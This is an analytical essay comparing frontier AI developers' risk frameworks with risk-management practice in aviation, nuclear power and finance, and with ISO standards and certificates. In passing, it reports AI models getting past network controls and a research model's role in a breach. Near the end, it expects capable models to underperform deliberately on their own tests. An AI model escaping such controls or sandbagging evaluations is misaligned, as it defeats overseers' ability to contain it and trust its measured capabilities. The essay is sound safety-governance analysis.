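Much of the criticism of AI developers' risk management relies on tools from banking, aviation and other older industries. Developers can reasonably object that those industries understand their dangers far better. The objection is strong for indicators of what a model can do, weaker for risk tolerance, and very weak for risk registers, because a company can fill in most of a register without forecasting a catastrophe.

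### Dangers with no accident record

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier AI developers, argues in *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) that conventional risk management "may not be adequate" for some of the risks from advanced AI, because developers have to prepare for capabilities and risks that don't exist yet.

The lack of data is probably the most serious difficulty. A nuclear engineer can often start from how frequently a component has failed in the past. Estimates of AI risk are mostly in words, and the few numbers tend to come from asking experts. Waiting for a record to build up wouldn't help much. A rule of thumb in statistics is that if something hasn't happened in n tries, its chance per try is probably below 3/n. After three years without an AI catastrophe, that upper limit is still 100% a year. Showing from experience alone that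 the risk was below 1% a year would take about 300 years without a catastrophe, and the models would have to stay the same throughout.

The Forum also points out that AI developers worry more about deliberate misuse than most industries do. Aviation safety, for example, is mainly about unintended failures. Unlike a faulty pump in a reactor, someone who wants a weapon will look for weak points and try whichever route the filters miss.

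The Forum raises three other difficulties. People use AI models for almost anything, whereas a reactor has one purpose, so an AI developer has many more risks to consider. The knowledge of biology that speeds up drug discovery could also help someone make a pathogen. And developers are planning for future models, so they depend heavily on expert advice and on threat modelling, which means working out who might cause harm with a model and how.

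Formal standards also change slowly. Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Frameworks and Standards*, a memo from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, note that ISO reviews its standards every five years. At the ninefold yearly growth in Anthropic's example, effective computing power would grow about 59,000-fold between reviews. This is a good reason not to write particular test scores into an international standard, but it matters less for a company's own risk register, which staff can change within hours.

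The Forum addresses this uncertainty with capability thresholds, which can keep a developer from building expensive safeguards too early or rushing to build them too late.

But thresholds don't have to replace the older tools, and the Forum says developers drew on nuclear energy, finance and national security when they designed their frameworks. The Forum also cites an example that counts against the objection, the British government's National Risk Register, which classes an event as catastrophic if it causes more than 1,000 deaths or tens of billions of pounds of damage. The register is published, covers rare disasters and rates likelihood as well as impact. It also includes terrorist attacks, whose planners adapt to defences too.

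### Planning for what nobody has foreseen

In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer argue that developers don't meet even the baseline expected in mature fields, although the worst accident in those fields is far smaller than human extinction. They wrote the paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit known for warning about superintelligence, as part of a series that doesn't represent the whole institute's views. They reviewed frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. None of the frameworks stated how much residual risk the company would accept or described a process for producing probabilities.

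Their main complaint is about unlisted risks. They say that mature industries assume they have probably missed something important. The petroleum industry often separates "known" risks, which have either a plan or a manager's explicit sign-off, from "unknown" ones, which the company hadn't formally expected even if somebody there knew about them. Part of investigating an accident or near miss is moving risks from the second group to the first. Nuclear plants have enough redundancy that operators can often recover from several unprecedented failures at once.

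Collman and colleagues want developers to quantify the risks they haven't anticipated too. A company could, for example, estimate a 5% chance of catastrophe from such risks. The figure would be a guess, but they argue that even a guess to the nearest factor of ten is useful, because 20%, 2% and 0.2% warrant very different decisions. They say NASA frequently publishes both its estimates of the chance of catastrophic failure and the levels at which it would stop.

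In an invented example, a developer lists ten risks and gives each a 0.1% chance a year, for a total of about 1%. It then adds a row for risks nobody has thought of, at 2%. Because that is about twice the other ten combined, the developer might do better to spend its next million dollars on general protections, such as monitoring and the ability to halt a model, than on a better filter for one listed risk.

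The developer could base the guess on how many of its recent serious incidents came through routes that weren't in the register. If four of the last ten did, the register is missing a lot. Anthropic's unfiltered contractor platforms would count as an incident of this kind. The OpenAI models that got past their network controls might also count, depending on whether OpenAI had listed that route beforehand. The count shows how far to trust the register, though it doesn't give the probability of a catastrophe.

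The companies have since changed all five frameworks, and some of the criticism is out of date. Collman and colleagues objected that developers treated test results as the most a model could do. OpenAI now treats the results of one-off tests as a lower bound. Anthropic's August report rates unknown kinds of severe misalignment, though only in words, not numbers.

Collman and colleagues think disaster is the most likely result if anyone builds superintelligence, and they expect a careful estimate to show that continuing is reckless. Their request doesn't depend on this view, though a developer might suspect that no figure would satisfy them. A company that puts the risk at one in a million could publish that figure and its reasons. They would also accept private sessions with auditors and regulators who had the skill to spot a bad estimate and the power to halt the work.

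If they are right, ordinary enterprise risk management may be too lenient a standard for AI. A register is mostly a list of risks that somebody has identified, so even a perfect one gives little information about the risks nobody has identified. The older industries also learned much of what they know from accidents. People drove mass-produced cars for more than fifty years before anyone invented the three-point seat belt, and society could absorb the deaths from car crashes in a way it couldn't absorb an AI catastrophe.

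### Where the frameworks and the standards differ

The Oxford memo is more favourable to the companies. Ziosi and colleagues compared the 2025 frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with several international standards, including ISO 31000, its AI counterpart ISO/IEC 23894, and a standard for medical devices. Three of the memo's 23 contributors worked at SaferAI, so the memo isn't entirely independent of SaferAI's scores.

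The frameworks and the standards share a basic sequence in which the company makes someone responsible, sets criteria, analyses the risk, compares the result with the criteria, and then acts. Some frameworks matched the standards closely on particular steps. Microsoft compared the risk before and after safeguards, as an ISO guide to writing safety standards recommends, and Meta linked each risk threshold to a decision to stop development, withhold a model or release it.

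Elsewhere, each side had things the other lacked:

| Step | What frameworks could take from standards | What standards could take from frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation | Enough staff and money for the people responsible; continual improvement | Channels for reporting serious incidents; testing by outsiders |
| Criteria | Reasons for each threshold, and a link to severity and likelihood | Thresholds for specific AI dangers |
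| Identification | A systematic search for new risks; a statement of what nobody knows | Threat modelling and attacks by testers |
| Analysis | A way to turn test results into likelihood and severity | Quick early tests that trigger deeper ones |
| Evaluation | A record of who weighed which evidence, and how | Decisions fixed in advance, such as stopping development |
| Treatment | A plan for putting safeguards in place; a check on the remaining risk | Misuse filters, staged release and other safeguards made for AI |

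Most entries in the middle column are omissions from public documents, and Ziosi and colleagues note that companies may do some of the missing work internally. Companies could address nearly all of the entries without knowing how likely a catastrophe is. A company can justify a threshold or record who weighed the evidence even if the evidence is poor.

There are fewer real conflicts, but one is over the meaning of risk. ISO 31000 defines it by its effect on an organisation's objectives, while the medical device standard combines the probability of harm with its severity. OpenAI's framework refers to marginal risk, and Microsoft's seems to rely on it too. Two careful teams using different definitions could therefore rate the same model differently.

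The other conflict is that the standards have a company start with a product's context, meaning what it is for and where people will use it, but a general-purpose model has no single purpose. Ziosi and colleagues think developers could still start with context for models they use internally, where it is clear, and could learn about outside uses by monitoring models after release.

According to the memo, it is also unclear whether a company's tiers mean the same thing for different dangers, which is a problem for anyone trying to build a register from the frameworks. On the bank's heat map, two risks of the same colour should be about equally bad. If "high" meant a 0.1% chance of disaster in biology and a 5% chance in cybersecurity, a manager who could add only one new safeguard might easily choose the wrong one.

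### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

Ziosi and colleagues set aside ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how an organisation manages AI, because risk management is only one part of it. But outside auditors can certify a company against it, and several developers hold certificates.

The certificates are useful evidence because the standard requires written records. According to *List of ISO 42001 mandatory documents*, a guide from the compliance consultancy Advisera, a company must document how it identifies and addresses AI risks, usually in an AI risk register. Speeki, a compliance firm, explains that the company can choose its own method and rate risks in words or numbers, provided it is consistent. iTeh's catalogue entry, *Information technology*, also lists internal audit and management review as part of the standard. A certified company therefore almost certainly has some written record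 of AI risks, though it might not call the record a register or quantify the risks.

The record only has to cover whatever is within the certificate's scope:

| Company | Published scope |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Consumer and business AI products and models |
| Anthropic | "Our AI management system" |
| Google | Google Cloud Platform, Google Workspace and the Gemini app |
| Microsoft | Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat, Azure AI Foundry Models, Security Copilot |
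| Amazon | Bedrock, Q Business, Textract and Transcribe |

The last three are lists of products and services. Google Cloud's *ISO/IEC 42001* doesn't name Google DeepMind's research or training. Microsoft's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 overview* covers its workplace assistants, and Microsoft announced the Azure and security certificates separately. Amazon's certificate covers four cloud services, and its auditor had no findings at the first follow-up in November 2025, according to Patil's *AWS successfully completed its first surveillance audit for ISO 42001:2023*. Unwanted model behavior during training could fall outside all three.

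OpenAI's scope is the broadest. OpenAI's *Security & privacy* says the company's system covers its models and products, and applies to OpenAI as both an "AI producer" and an "AI provider". The producer role suggests that the scope includes development, but the page doesn't specify whether it includes unreleased research models like the one mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach. Customers also can't check the scope for each product, because OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026) has columns for security and privacy standards but none for this standard.

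Anthropic (2025) announced that the auditor Schellman had certified it, and described the certificate as independent validation of a framework to "identify, assess and mitigate" risks. The announcement doesn't mention a register. Anthropic lists the certificate among its credentials on a help page about its commercial products, so the certificate might cover only those products. Cloud Security Alliance's public *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) doesn't include a scope statement that would show whether it does.

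Certification auditors also check only samples. EY CertifyPoint warns on a Google certificate that, for this reason, it doesn't offer "any form of assurance on the performance" of the company. That certificate is for information security, but sampling limits an AI audit in the same way. If five of a register's 100 entries are badly out of date and the auditor checks ten at random, there is a 58% chance of missing all five.

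The certificates are still better evidence than a company's own statement, because an outsider has inspected something. They make it very likely that these companies keep AI risk records for the products covered. It is unknown whether any of those records has a row for biological weapons, with an owner and a date for the next improvement. A company could resolve most of this uncertainty by publishing its scope statement and confirming that its risk records include the dangers in its safety framework.

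### Which gaps does novelty excuse?

Most of a risk register doesn't require a forecast. The ratings do, but they can be rough or in words, as Anthropic's already are. A developer can name the person responsible for biological risks even if its experts disagree a thousandfold about the odds. An auditor can check whether a filter is running without knowing how many attackers it will stop. The range of uses that the Forum mentions would make the register longer, and fast progress would mean updating it more often, but neither is a reason to do without one.

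Secrecy is a better excuse, but only for not publishing the risk register. A developer that keeps a good register privately isn't falling short, and it could still publish the risk owners' roles and the review dates, which would tell an attacker almost nothing.

The leading developers seem to accept that they can learn about oversight from finance. In September 2026, OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (The Straits Times, 2026). *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the planned body is modelled on FINRA, through which American brokers regulate themselves. FINRA requires brokers to designate a supervisor for each type of business. Companies that want this kind of regulator can hardly argue that AI is too new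 for them to name risk owners.

Many ordinary firms don't follow textbook risk management either, as the survey that COSO commissioned showed. But few of those firms say their products might cause a global catastrophe, so nuclear plants and airlines are a fairer comparison for AI developers than the average company.

The novelty of AI risks only partly excuses a developer for not stating its risk tolerance. Novelty explains why the developer can't calculate its risk precisely, but it still chooses how much risk to accept every time it releases a model. Leaving that limit unstated makes internal arguments harder to settle. Two colleagues may agree on the odds of harm but disagree about whether a safeguard is good enough because only one of them finds those odds acceptable, and further testing can't resolve that disagreement.

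A limit is useful even with very uncertain estimates. Suppose a developer will accept a 1% chance a year of a certain catastrophe, and its experts' estimates differ by a factor of 20:

- If the estimates run from 0.01% to 0.2%, the model passes whoever is right.
- If they run from 2% to 40%, it fails whoever is right.
- If they run from 0.2% to 4%, the developer needs a rule for doubtful cases. It could treat them as over the limit, much as OpenAI does with its capability thresholds.

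The Frontier Model Forum argues that companies shouldn't have the final word on how much risk is acceptable, because the question involves society's values and needs public debate. That is a good reason for a developer to call its limit provisional, but not to keep it private, since the public can't debate a limit it hasn't seen.

The excuse for falling short of ordinary enterprise risk management is strongest for capability indicators. Aviation's numerical limit works because engineers can trace how a failed part leads to a crash. Nobody has a comparable way to estimate the chance of a blackout from a score on a hacking test. This may be why SaferAI's peer ceiling was lowest for risk analysis.

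Unlike a pressure gauge, an AI model may also be able to interfere with its own test. Collman and colleagues, who criticise the frameworks, expect highly capable models to be able to underperform on purpose. This gives developers a reason not to rely on a fixed test score. A developer can fairly use judgement as well, provided it explains how it reached the decision.

By contrast, a developer can directly measure many indicators of how well its safeguards work, such as the time it takes to halt a model. It could also measure the share of routes into its models that have a working filter, set the required level at 100% and check it every week, without any theory of how a catastrophe would happen.
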